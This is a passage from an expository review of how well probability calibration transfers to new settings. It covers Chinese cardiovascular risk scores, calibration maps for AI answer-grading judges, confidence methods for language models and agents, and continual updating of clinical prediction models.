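| Score | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China-PAR | 4.1 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 26.2 |
| Pooled cohort equations | 39.9 | 26.7 | 86.3 | 92.8 |

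Recalibration helped somewhat for men, but the statistic got worse for women, and predictions were now too high for women in the highest-risk groups. This may be partly because the method enters a population's incidence directly as its average person's risk, which makes the predictions too high.

*Performance of atherosclerotic cardiovascular risk prediction models* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studied the Fangshan cohort of 11,169 people in rural northern China. According to the Kailuan paper, the American equations underestimated risk in this cohort by 76% in men and 88% in women, and still by more than 80% in both sexes after recalibration. Recalibration should have removed most of the average error, because it sets the average predicted risk to the cohort's own incidence. The most likely explanation is therefore a problem with the incidence figures or the calculation, rather than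 with the risk factors.

The people who recalibrated the scores in Xinjiang and Fangshan could discover that recalibration had gone wrong only by comparing the new predictions with local outcomes. This is true even if the failures reflect poor execution, as supporters of simple recalibration can fairly argue. In the CHERRY study, recalibration greatly improved the American equations' overall calibration, although errors remained in the highest-risk groups.

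Other researchers in China have also moved towards local corrections. In *WHO cardiovascular disease risk prediction model performance in 10 regions, China*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023) calculated separate recalibration parameters for ten regions. A review, *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction models in the Chinese population*, found that China-PAR performed better than two American scores overall, but still called for more testing and for adaptation to local settings.

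### Borrowed calibration maps for AI judges

Machine-learning researchers have also known for years that calibration often gets worse when the data change. Afrin and Shihab cite an early study of this, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues.

In their own audit of AI judges, the answer-grading models mentioned earlier, Afrin and Shihab tested on a large scale whether a calibration map fitted on one task works on another. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, then gave a number from 0 to 1 for how correct the candidate was. They treated this number as the judge's confidence that the candidate was correct. Fixed rules determined whether it was actually correct, for example by matching the final number in a mathematics problem or running a program's official tests.

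The questions came from eight domains: mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, finding answers in a passage, two kinds of yes-or-no question, summarization, programming, and questions designed to elicit false answers. Pairing each domain as a source with every other domain as a target gives 56 transfers per judge. Eight small open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters judged all the answers, for 448 primary transfers. Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters added 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025, added 56. The eight small judges then graded answers from a second model, adding another 448. The total was 1,176 transfers across 13 judges.

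Each domain had 40 questions. The researchers fitted each calibration map on 24 questions from the source domain and tested it on 24 from the target. The target's other 16 questions served as a small graded sample for fitting a rival map. The researchers counted how often each correction gave a worse Brier score than the judge's raw scores. The table shows the 448 primary transfers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

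| Correction | Fitted on | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.414 | |
| Platt scaling | source | 0.362 | 34% (18–48%) |
| Temperature scaling | source | 0.267 | 13% (2–26%) |
| Platt scaling | 16 target answers | 0.278 | 12% (0–31%) |
| Temperature scaling | 16 target answers | 0.243 | 9% (0–24%) |

Every correction helped on average, but the raw scores were poor. Their Brier score was 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%. Even temperature scaling fitted on the source didn't quite reach 0.25. Much of its benefit may therefore come from pulling very overconfident scores towards 50%, which would help in almost any domain.

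Platt scaling probably transfers worse because its intercept is fitted to the source's accuracy. In a fifth of the source fits, the slope fell almost to zero, so the map gave every answer nearly the same probability regardless of the judge's score. Suppose 90% of answers are correct in the source and only 30% in the target. A map that assigns 90% to every answer has a Brier score of 0.57 in the target, more than twice as bad as always assigning 50%.

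Better judges had more to lose from a borrowed map.

| Judges | Brier score of raw scores | Change with source-fitted Platt scaling | Change with target-fitted Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small models | 0.414 | −0.052 | −0.136 |
| Four 7–9B models | 0.299 | +0.018 | −0.118 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | +0.052 | −0.052 |

For the four 7–9B judges, the source-fitted map was harmful on average and made 55% of transfers worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, its harm was as large as the target-fitted map's benefit. Afrin and Shihab regard the trend as suggestive because it depends on one frontier judge. The trend makes sense, though, because almost any correction improves very bad probabilities, while good ones are easily made worse.

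A calibration map fitted on other domains can also make decisions worse even when it improves the Brier score. The researchers fitted Platt scaling on all the domains except the one in use, then accepted every answer with a corrected score of at least 0.5. The correction pushed so many scores below the threshold that the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the expected loss rose by more than 40%.

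The main results held when the second model supplied the answers. With those answers, source-fitted Platt scaling made 24% of transfers worse, and temperature scaling on 16 target answers made 5% worse. But the intervals in the first table are wide, so the difference between 13% and 9% could easily be chance. With 24 questions for fitting and 24 for testing, the result of any single transfer is very noisy.

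The answers came from models with only 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, whose mistakes may be much easier to spot than those of current models. The judges had to reply with a bare number, without reasoning, and two of the small judges often failed to do so. Slight rewordings of the instruction changed the overall failure rate from 2% to 11%. The audit is therefore good evidence that using a calibration map borrowed from another setting can do harm, but a poor guide to how often this happens with today's best models.

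### Why similar accuracy is no guarantee

Afrin and Shihab tested whether a developer can skip the local test when the source and target domains are about equally difficult. They compared difficulty using the accuracy gap, the difference between the shares of correct answers in the two domains. If so, a Platt map borrowed from the source should do more harm when the gap is larger.

The correlation was only 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With answers from the second model, it fell to 0.09. Using the same graded answers to measure both the gap and the harm would have inflated the correlation to 0.44, because chance errors would then have affected both. The raw scores' Brier score on the 16 target answers did predict the error after correction, but a developer has to grade answers from the target to calculate either the Brier score or the gap.

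A simple example also proves that the gap can't be enough. In it, a judge gives half the answers a confidence of 25% and the other half 75%.

| Confidence | Correct in source | Correct in target A | Correct in target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| All answers | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both targets have an accuracy gap of zero. In target A the confidence is perfectly calibrated, and in target B it is wrong by 50 points on every answer. Target B is extreme, because the judge would have to rate wrong answers above right ones. But if half the answers were correct at both confidence levels, the gap would still be zero and the confidence would be wrong by 25 points.

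A large gap can still prove something. If a map is right on average in the source, its calibration error in the target must satisfy

error ≥ |change in accuracy| − |change in average confidence|.

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% while average confidence falls from 80% to 75%. Confidence is then 15 points too high on average, so the calibration error is at least 15 points. If average confidence had also fallen to 60%, the gap between the averages would be zero, but the model could still be miscalibrated because errors at different confidence levels could cancel.

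Afrin and Shihab turned this inequality into a statistical certificate, a rule that rejects a map only when its error must exceed some tolerance. Since a developer has only samples, the rule subtracts a margin for sampling error:

ε = √( ln(4(K + 1)/δ) / 2n ).

n is the number of graded answers, K is the number of maps under test and δ is the permitted chance of a mistake. The general form of the rule also allows for the map being slightly wrong in the source, and subtracts 4ε for the source and 2ε for the target. With six maps, δ = 0.05 and 16 answers from each domain, ε is 0.44. The margins then add up to more than 2.6, but two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the certificate can never reject anything.

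With 1,024 graded answers from each domain, ε falls to about 0.056 and the margins add up to 0.33. To prove that a map's error exceeds 10 points, the developer must still observe a discrepancy of more than 43 points. In simulations based on the judges' real scores, nearly all the maps had errors above 10 points. The certificate detected none of these maps with up to 256 answers, 2% with 512 and 13% with 1,024. It never flagged a map wrongly, but a developer who assumed that an unflagged map was accurate to within 10 points would usually have been wrong. The researchers recommend using 16 graded answers to fit a temperature instead. They also prove that no method can guarantee calibration from ungraded target data without further assumptions.

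### An error limit that fails on a harder benchmark

Some developers need only a rule for which answers to trust, not exact probabilities. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) provides one for AI judges that choose the better of two responses. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and SCOPE averages the two probabilities, which largely cancels out any preference for the response shown first. It then accepts only judgments whose uncertainty is below a threshold, chosen so that at most 10% of the accepted judgments are wrong.

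SCOPE sets the threshold using comparisons for which the human preference is known. Each wrong judgment it accepts adds 0.9 to a running total, and each right one subtracts 0.1. SCOPE picks the loosest threshold that leaves the total at −1 or below. If it accepts 1,000 judgments, for example, at most 99 can be wrong. The method comes with a proof that the expected error rate stays within the limit if the calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that they could be random draws from the same pool.

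Badshah and colleagues tested what happens without that condition, using three benchmarks and four judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates among the judges.

| Threshold set on | Error on MT-Bench | Error on RewardBench | Error on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 9.8–10.0% | 3.5–5.3% | 7.9–9.9% |
| RewardBench | 15.7–19.3% | 9.8–9.9% | 14.9–20.3% |
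| Chatbot Arena | 9.9–12.2% | 3.8–6.7% | 9.8–10.0% |

The error stayed within the limit whenever the threshold came from the same benchmark. When the threshold came from RewardBench, which is easier, the error on the other two benchmarks was up to twice the limit. A threshold from a harder benchmark kept the error within the limit on RewardBench but rejected more judgments than necessary. For one judge, the MT-Bench threshold accepted 67% of RewardBench judgments, when 98% could safely have been accepted. Thresholds from MT-Bench also worked on Chatbot Arena, which is similar in difficulty, but with thresholds from Chatbot Arena, three of the four judges slightly exceeded the limit on MT-Bench. The paper nevertheless says that thresholds transferred between the two.

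In this case, a difference in accuracy was a sign of trouble. The judge with the 20.3% error rate was right on 89% of RewardBench comparisons and 79% of Chatbot Arena comparisons. On RewardBench, it could accept nearly everything and stay within the limit. With the same threshold, it also accepted nearly everything on Chatbot Arena, including most of its mistakes. A large accuracy gap can therefore be a useful warning, but a small one doesn't guarantee that a threshold will still work.

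### Predicting the success of unfamiliar agents

A third study offers more mixed evidence, because most of its transfers went fairly well. It concerns AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps. Running them is expensive, so developers may want to stop a run early if they can already tell how it will end. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested a predictor that observes an agent's first steps and stops the run once it is at least 95% confident of success or failure.

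Cao used 4,989 runs by ten agents on 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Cao fitted the predictor and its Platt calibration on nine agents, then applied them to the tenth. Across all ten agents, confidence in success was on average only about two percentage points too high. But the predictor stopped 235 runs by GPT-5-mini with an average confidence of 97% in success, and only 78% of those runs succeeded. A developer who checked only the average across agents would miss this overconfidence.

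Agents also differ in their overall success rates, so Cao used each agent's actual results to adjust the predictions. The average errors fell to 1.7 points for predictions of success and 4.2 for predictions of failure. The GPT-5-mini error was still 14 points.

Next, for each of the 45 possible pairs of agents, Cao trained one predictor on the other eight agents and applied it to the pair. Both agents in a pair shared a predictor, so retraining couldn't explain any difference between them. The median difference between their calibration errors was 1.8 points for success and 3.9 for failure, both below the five-point threshold that Cao had set in advance for calling the problem widespread. But the predictors overestimated GPT-5-mini's chance of success by about 14 points and Claude Opus 4.6's chance of failure by about 11 points, whichever agent each was paired with.

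These two results are not fully independent, because each repetition used the same runs by the same agent and changed only the predictor. Cao also tried to replicate the results on a second benchmark, TerminalBench. The predictor's confidence in success never rose high enough to stop a GPT-5-mini run. For Claude Opus 4.6, it predicted failure 45 times and its confidence was about six points too high, with an interval from −11 to +26. The errors may be specific to the first benchmark, or the second test may have been too small to detect them.

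The study is evidence against the idea that calibration usually collapses in a new setting. A developer who applied this predictor to a new agent would probably have gotten well-calibrated confidence estimates. But the average results did not reveal the two exceptions, and Cao recommends checking calibration on each new agent before using confidence thresholds to end its runs.

### Whether benchmarks resemble real use

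None of these AI studies tracked a system in real use, so the shifts they tested may be larger or smaller than those in deployment. Moving a judge from mathematics to summarization is a larger shift than most companies would attempt, and the texts of any two tasks in Afrin and Shihab's audit hardly overlapped. If a company's users ask questions much like those in its benchmark, the audit's failure rates are higher than the company should expect.

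The audit's results could also be too optimistic. Benchmark questions are usually clear and have an agreed answer, while users leave out context, change their minds and ask about recent events. A calibration map that works across benchmarks might still fail on users' questions. The audit also used only English questions.

Chatbot Arena offers a rough check, because its comparisons come from members of the public who chatted with AI models and chose the response they preferred. The error on these comparisons was between 8% and 10% with thresholds from MT-Bench, but between 15% and 20% with thresholds from RewardBench, so the size of the shift to the same users depended on the benchmark. A company can't tell from these figures whether its own shift is small or large, because its customers may differ from both the benchmarks and the Chatbot Arena public.

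The objection does mean nobody should quote the 34% as the chance that a calibration map will fail in deployment. It is weaker against the Chinese evidence, which includes large errors in both directions and comes from the kinds of people whose risk doctors would use China-PAR to estimate.

A harder problem for the view is deciding what counts as a new setting. China-PAR's predictions were accurate for men in the Xinjiang villages but too low for women, and a single test on everyone would have hidden the difference. Dividing the women further by age or ethnicity, however, would soon leave too few in each group to test calibration. The prediction interval from the COVID-19 study suggests a compromise. If a company tested its model with ten clients and found that calibration barely varied, it could reasonably take more risk with the eleventh than if calibration had varied widely.

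Testing calibration also takes more data than correcting it. Sixteen graded answers were enough to fit a useful temperature in the judge audit, and Badshah and colleagues kept the average error below 10% with as few as 50 comparisons from the target. But if a system is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on 16 answers has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the developer can hardly tell whether the correction has worked. A calibration curve needs at least 200 right and 200 wrong answers, by the minimum given earlier, and the developer would have to grade about 1,000 answers to find enough wrong ones.

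## The view that models can learn confidence that holds on new tasks

Many AI researchers accept that calibration maps often fail on new tasks, but they attribute this to the maps themselves. A temperature is one number fitted to one set of questions, so it is unlikely to suit every other set. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the best temperature for a version of the open language model Llama 3.1 was 2.2 on multiple-choice questions, which lowers confidence. On Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses, it was 0.53, which raises confidence. Using the Alpaca temperature on the multiple-choice questions increased the ECE from 18 percentage points to 25.

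On this view, the solution is to make confidence adapt to the task. If a question or an answer contains signs of how likely the model is to be right, a system could learn to detect them and lower its confidence on hard tasks, even if nobody has graded answers from those tasks. Researchers have tried fitting corrections across many domains, training a second model to examine the new task, and training the model itself or a small companion model to produce better confidence estimates.

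### Fitting across many domains

ImageNet-C is a benchmark of photographs damaged in 15 ways, such as added noise, at five levels of severity. With the undamaged photographs, that makes 76 domains. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), Yu, Bates and colleagues fitted a single temperature to a mixture of all 76. Confidence looked well calibrated on the mixture, but calibration was much worse on individual domains, presumably because overconfidence on badly damaged photographs cancelled out underconfidence on clearer ones.

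Their alternative, multi-domain temperature scaling, predicts a separate temperature for each input. The researchers fit a temperature in each domain, using examples with known answers. They then record each example's features, the numbers the network computes just before its final layer, and use linear regression to predict the domain's temperature from them. If clear photographs needed a temperature of 1.2 and very noisy ones 2.4, the regression might predict 1.7 for a new, slightly noisy photograph from an unknown source.

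The table shows the average ECE, in percentage points, on domains that the researchers did not use for fitting. All three rows are for ResNet-50 networks.

| Benchmark | Uncorrected | One temperature | Predicted temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (damaged photographs) | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| RxRx1 (microscope images of cells) | 26.2 | 13.8 | 5.3 |
| GLDv2 (photographs of landmarks) | 11.4 | 10.8 | 9.8 |

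The improvement on RxRx1 is impressive because the researchers fitted the method on only four laboratory experiments and tested it on 14 others. The method also let them estimate accuracy without grading the model's predictions, since a calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. With predicted temperatures, these estimates were off by an average of 4.8 points in the new experiments, compared with 13.7 points with a single temperature.

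Yu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the learned map can be from the best possible one in a new domain. The limit is lower when the map works well in every known domain and the new domain's inputs resemble a mixture of the known ones. It also includes the error that even the best single map would have across the old and new domains. That error can be large under conditional shift, and calculating it requires outcomes from the new domain.

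### Reading the new task first

Pooled results are misleading for language models too. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) tested LLaMA-65B on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The ECE was lower for all subjects together than for most individual subjects. Someone revising for an algebra exam asks mostly about algebra, so the combined figure is a poor guide to how far she can trust the answers.

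Li and colleagues trained a smaller language model to read 20 questions from a new task, without their answers, and predict a precision curve. For each of ten confidence thresholds, the curve shows what share of the answers with confidence above that threshold are correct. They trained the model on 20,000 random mixtures of subjects, such as 80% biology and 20% history, and calculated the true curve for each mixture from the known correct answers. They penalised overestimates five times as heavily as underestimates, because an overestimate leads people to trust wrong answers.

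A developer can use the curve to choose a threshold or to correct individual confidences. Suppose 100 answers have a confidence above 0.5, and the curve predicts that 80% of them are correct. Of these, 60 have a confidence above 0.8, and the curve predicts that 90% of those are correct. That makes 80 correct answers in total, 54 of them above 0.8, which leaves 26 correct among the other 40. The corrected confidence for answers between 0.5 and 0.8 is therefore 26/40, or 65%.

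On MMLU, the method reduced the ECE from 10.9 to 7.4 points for LLaMA-65B and from 6.3 to 5.3 for Google's PaLM 2. A single temperature fitted on all subjects left PaLM 2's ECE at 6.3, and fitting a temperature to the 20 questions with their correct answers raised it to 7.9. A temperature fitted to 16 graded answers did improve the calibration of Afrin and Shihab's judges, but PaLM 2 was much better calibrated to begin with, so a small, noisy sample was more likely to make its calibration worse.

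The MMLU test used new mixtures of the same 57 subjects that appeared in training. Li and colleagues ran a harder test on XNLI, a benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another. XNLI covers ten genres in 15 languages, and the researchers kept ten of these 150 domains out of training. They used the predicted curves to choose thresholds above which at least 90% of answers should be correct. The thresholds met this target for 74% of mixtures of the new domains, compared with 63% for a threshold based on the average training curve. The method missed the target for about a quarter of the mixtures, even though the new domains posed the same kind of problem as the old ones.

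In a related method, *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024), an auxiliary model learns from several tasks to predict a temperature for a new task from its unlabelled examples. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version works only for multiple-choice questions.

### Training the model itself

A language model can also learn to state a probability along with its answer. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state a probability twice per question, before they start reasoning and after they answer. They trained the models on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the attempts with the highest rewards more likely.

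Each attempt earns one point for a correct answer, one for following the required format, and up to one for each confidence:

reward for confidence before reasoning = 1 − (p₁ − s)²

reward for confidence after answering = 1 − (p₂ − c)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two stated probabilities. s is the share of the model's attempts at the problem that were correct, and c is 1 if this particular attempt was correct and 0 if it was not. If the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the ideal p₁ is 75% every time. The ideal p₂ is 100% for the six correct attempts and 0% for the other two.

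The squared penalty favors accurate probabilities even when the model can't tell which attempts are correct. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the average penalty is 0.21 points for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. The point for a correct answer is also necessary, because without it the model could avoid the penalty entirely by giving wrong answers and stating 0%.

The next table shows the ECE, in percentage points, of the confidence stated after answering. "Before" is the same model when it had learned only the format. GPQA has difficult science questions, TriviaQA has trivia, and SimpleQA has short factual questions that these models rarely get right.

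| Test set | Accuracy, 7B | Before | After | Accuracy, 30B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78% | 20.8 | 2.8 | 82% | 13.7 | 2.2 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 27.6 | 8.2 | 57% | 29.8 | 11.1 |
| GPQA | 38% | 41.9 | 9.3 | 58% | 24.8 | 2.5 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 72.0 | 29.6 | 5% | 88.7 | 39.9 |

Training on mathematics alone greatly reduced the error on all three other benchmarks. The details of the training also mattered more on new tasks than on familiar ones. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, so that s became the target for the later confidence and c for the earlier one, the 7B model did slightly better on mathematics. But its ECE rose from 8.2 to 12.8 points on TriviaQA and from 29.6 to 52.9 on SimpleQA. The researchers suggest that having the model estimate its chances before reasoning may teach it to notice signs of difficulty in the question itself.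 These results are some of the best evidence that the training method is partly responsible for poor transfer.

The weak result on SimpleQA is still serious. The 7B model was right about 5% of the time, and its confidence probably averaged around 35%. Finlay and colleagues say that SimpleQA is a more extreme shift and needs separate interpretation, because the figures rest on relatively few correct answers. But 4,326 questions with three answers each should give roughly 650 correct answers, so chance can't explain an error this large. Their point about the extreme shift is fairer, since no other test set was nearly as hard. But a developer may not know in advance that users' questions will be this hard.

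The GPQA result for the 7B model is also less impressive than it looks. Its Brier score was 0.246, worse than the 0.236 it would have received by assigning 38% confidence to every answer. The model's average confidence was roughly right, which is useful on an unfamiliar task, but its confidence hardly distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. The 30B model did better, with a Brier score of 0.205, compared with 0.244 for assigning the same confidence to every answer.

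Jin and colleagues' method, CALM, fine-tunes the model so that its ordinary output probabilities are less extreme, rather than asking it for a probability. Each token (a word or part of a word) gets its own multiplier and constant, which adjust the token's logit, instead of all tokens sharing one temperature. Training has two levels. The lower level trains the model to give the correct answers in the training data. The upper level changes the multipliers and constants to spread probability over more options on held-out questions, provided that the model still fits the training answers.

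The upper level needs no correct answers. It spreads out the model's probabilities, which should bring confidence closer to accuracy because models trained on human preferences are usually overconfident. But the objective doesn't indicate when to stop spreading them out.

The researchers trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and tested them on TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the share of 20 sampled answers that had the same meaning. The average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 8.5 to 6.7 points. It halved from 7.4 to 3.7 for Mistral but stayed at about 7.2 for OLMo 2. The test used only 300 questions, so small differences may be due to chance.

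CALM made larger improvements when Jin and colleagues trained on Alpaca and tested on multiple-choice questions, but these improvements are harder to trust. Mistral's ECE fell from 33.5 to 8.2 points, but its accuracy also fell, from 60% to 52%. When they repeated the training three times with different random seeds, ECE averaged 14.9 points, with a standard deviation of 12.1. They acknowledge this and note that the average still improved for all four models.

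They also tried up to 12 combinations of learning rates per model and kept the one with the lowest ECE, subject to a minimum accuracy. The ECEs listed for the chosen combinations are identical to the reported test results. If the researchers chose these combinations on the test questions, they used graded answers from the target task to help decide when to stop, and a developer facing a new task doesn't have such answers.

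### Training a companion

Another option is to leave the language model unchanged and train a small network to predict whether the model's answer is correct. The network's input is the model's internal state, the numbers it computes while producing the answer. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called CoCal. While a language model learns mathematics by reinforcement learning, a program checks the huge number of answers it produces. CoCal saves the model's internal state for each answer and trains the small network on these states and the results of the checks. This training data includes answers from every stage of the model's training, including its many early mistakes.

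The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested the companion on five sets of factual questions. When they asked the trained model for its confidence, the ECE was 61.2 points, compared with 10.4 with CoCal. An otherwise identical companion, trained only on answers from the finished model, had an ECE of 17.6. On mathematics, the gap between the two companions was less than two points, so the wider range of training examples seems to have helped mainly on new tasks.

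RLCR, an earlier method that rewards the model for accurate stated confidence, had an ECE of 35.4 on the same factual questions. But these comparisons depend heavily on how researchers implement competing methods. In Ni and colleagues' mathematics tests, the model trained with RLCR was almost ten points less accurate than the model used with CoCal. In Finlay and colleagues' mathematics tests, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point compared with ordinary training, although it lowered their 30B model's accuracy on GPQA by 17 points.

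Part of CoCal's success may come from a built-in bias towards low confidence. In the version with an ECE of 10.4, the target for a wrong answer is zero, and the target for a correct answer is the model's success rate on that question. If the model solves a problem half the time, the targets for that problem average 25% rather than 50%. On SQuAD, where 32% of answers were correct, this version had an ECE of 3.7 points, against 7.4 for a version with plain right-or-wrong targets. On WebQuestions, where 57% were correct, it did slightly worse than the plain version, with 14.3 against 13.0. A downward bias helps when the new task is harder than the old one, but developers can't count on new tasks being harder.

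Ni and colleagues also applied the companion to versions of Qwen3-8B from other stages of training or trained with other methods. Across training stages, the ECE stayed between 9.2 and 11.9 points. The companion also improved the confidence of models trained with a second rival method, DCPO, but its benefit was inconsistent for later versions of the RLCR model. Ni and colleagues suspect that RLCR changes the internal states too much, because it makes the model reason about its confidence. A companion for one model family would therefore probably be useless for another without retraining. A companion also can't work if the developer has no access to the model's internal state.

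Training CoCal still requires correct answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses agreement between repeated answers instead. Its method, BASC, has the model answer each calibration question twice and records whether the two answers match. The researchers use half the questions to train a logistic regression that predicts a match from the model's internal state. They use the other half to compare predicted and actual matches and fit a calibration map, which can rise in steps but never fall. The model then needs to answer each new question only once.

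A single match or mismatch is weak evidence about any one question, so BASC uses the match rate across many questions with similar scores as its confidence. If the model's second answer matches its first on 70 of 100 such questions, the confidence is about 70%. This works if a model tends to repeat its correct answers and vary its wrong ones.

Zollo and colleagues tested three kinds of shift: between groups of languages on a multilingual mathematics benchmark, between that benchmark and another mathematics benchmark, and among three question-answering benchmarks. The table gives the average ECE in percentage points. The starting point is token probability, the average probability the model assigned to the words it produced. The simpler version of BASC corrects this average directly, without the logistic regression.

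| Shift between | Token probability | Simpler BASC | Full BASC | Agreement among 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 13.5 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| Mathematics benchmarks | 10.1 | 14.0 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Question-answering benchmarks | 29.0 | 18.0 | 15.7 | 14.1 |

Full BASC hardly improved calibration when moved from one mathematics benchmark to another, and the simpler version made it worse. Without any shift, the simpler version was better calibrated, with an average ECE of 6.9 points against 8.3 for full BASC. As with the swapped targets in CALIBER, the method that did better on familiar questions did worse on new ones, so developers can't choose a method for deployment by its results on the source benchmark.

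The last column involves no transfer, because it measures agreement directly on each new question by sampling 100 more answers. Its error on question answering is still 14.1 points, probably because models often repeat the same wrong answer. Full BASC's error there is close to that, at 15.7, so most of it comes from using agreement as a substitute for correctness, which better transfer wouldn't fix. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that BASC inherits this weakness. They also prove that BASC's confidence approaches the true rate of agreement as the number of calibration questions grows, but note that the proof doesn't apply under shift.

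### How new are the new tasks?

In these papers, "out of distribution" usually means another public benchmark. Mathematics and trivia are very different subjects, but both have short answers that a program or another model can check. Users often ask for things that have no single correct answer, such as a summary or advice. Three of the four 2026 papers also use TriviaQA as a test set. If researchers keep the methods that do well on a few familiar benchmarks, good results on those benchmarks gradually become weaker evidence of how the methods will do on new tasks.

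Finlay and colleagues partly answer this. They used only mathematics problems to choose which version of each model to test, then ran that version on every other benchmark without further adjustment, so their improvement on TriviaQA is unlikely to come from tuning on TriviaQA. They also call for tests on more model families, training data and tasks. The 2026 papers cover only open models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest current models.

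These methods also can't detect that the correct answers have changed, however well they are trained. In the earlier example of a software library with renamed functions, the model's internal states and the consistency of its answers stay the same, so learned confidence can't reflect the fall in accuracy. The case for learned confidence is much stronger when the new questions are recognisably harder than in cases like this.

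Averages can also hide tasks on which the methods fail. Yu and colleagues' predicted temperatures beat a single temperature on more than half of the new domains in each benchmark but did slightly worse on the rest. Li and colleagues' recalibrator lowered PaLM 2's average error on MMLU, yet the uncorrected model was better calibrated on 38% of the test mixtures. A developer can't tell from the average whether a method will help on their particular task.

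Yu and colleagues' results suggest a good reply, at least for their own method. The losses were small, and the gains were large in the domains where using a single temperature gave an error above eight points. A developer who mainly wants to avoid very bad calibration could reasonably accept those losses.

The remaining errors are a bigger problem and tend to be largest on the hardest tasks, as CALIBER's results on SimpleQA show. CoCal's average error was about 7 points on the three factual sets where the model was right at least 30% of the time, and about 15 points on MuSiQue and PopQA, where it was right 11% and 22% of the time. The models become less confident on harder questions, but not by enough. Difficulty isn't the only cause, since CALIBER's 30B model was about equally accurate on GPQA and TriviaQA but had more than four times the calibration error on TriviaQA.

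Supporters can reply that the realistic alternative is a temperature fitted on a benchmark, which may well be worse. Learned confidence can also become better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which a correction with one intercept and one positive slope can't achieve. On the factual questions, CoCal reached an AUROC of up to 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the model's stated confidence. A developer could start from learned confidence, then grade a few hundred real answers to correct the average confidence. Grading would also be the only way to find out whether the developer's task is more like GPQA or SimpleQA.

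## The view that calibration expires and needs continual updating

A developer can check whether a system is calibrated this month by grading a few hundred of its answers. But the users, the facts and the model may all have changed by next year, so some researchers think that even a correct test in the right setting eventually goes out of date.

Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) make this case for medical risk scores in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. They want hospitals to run a permanent system that collects outcomes, checks the score against them and updates it accordingly, and they object to treating development and testing as jobs that researchers do once.

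A score can even be out of date on the day it is released. Suppose researchers build one from five years of data in which the outcome became steadily more common. If the coefficients are fixed, the score fits the average risk over those years, so it already underestimates the risk at the end of the period.

### Fixed, periodic and continual updating

Jenkins and colleagues compare five ways of maintaining a score. The last two are their proposals.

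| When researchers update the score | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Never | | Can quickly become miscalibrated |
| When an opportunity arises | EuroSCORE | Responds slowly to drift |
| At fixed intervals | QRISK | Can still drift between updates |
| When continual monitoring shows a need | | Requires a constant flow of outcomes |
| Continually, as new data arrive | | Hard to test and explain |

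The second version of EuroSCORE came 13 years after the first. QRISK's developers update it every year with recent data and sometimes add risk factors, as they did when QRISK2 became QRISK3. According to *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System*, the US veterans' health system recalibrates its model of hospital deaths every year to keep up with changes in diagnosis, record-keeping and treatment.

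A continually updated model can estimate different risks for two patients with identical risk factors if they arrive on different dates. The simplest version includes the date as a predictor. Another version adjusts the existing coefficients as outcomes come in and gradually gives older outcomes less weight.

Such a model is difficult to validate because, if it changes after every patient, each version is tested on only one patient. Jenkins and colleagues therefore propose validating the whole system rather than each version. The model predicts a patient's risk, the hospital records what happens, and the model learns from that patient only afterwards. A long record of accurate predictions would show that the updating works. Economic forecasters already use this approach, called prequential testing, but Jenkins and colleagues say it needs more research before hospitals can rely on it.

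They also list practical drawbacks of continual updating. Routine hospital records are often less complete than research data, and few hospitals have the software or expertise to keep updating a model. A patient's predicted risk might also change between visits because the model has changed, even if their health is stable.

### EuroSCORE and better surgery on sicker patients

The best-known example of calibration drift is the logistic EuroSCORE, a heart surgery risk score built on data from patients who had their operations by the end of 1995. Across 317,292 operations in England and Wales between 2001 and 2011, the hospital death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.76 to 0.37, so by the end the score predicted nearly three times as many deaths as occurred.

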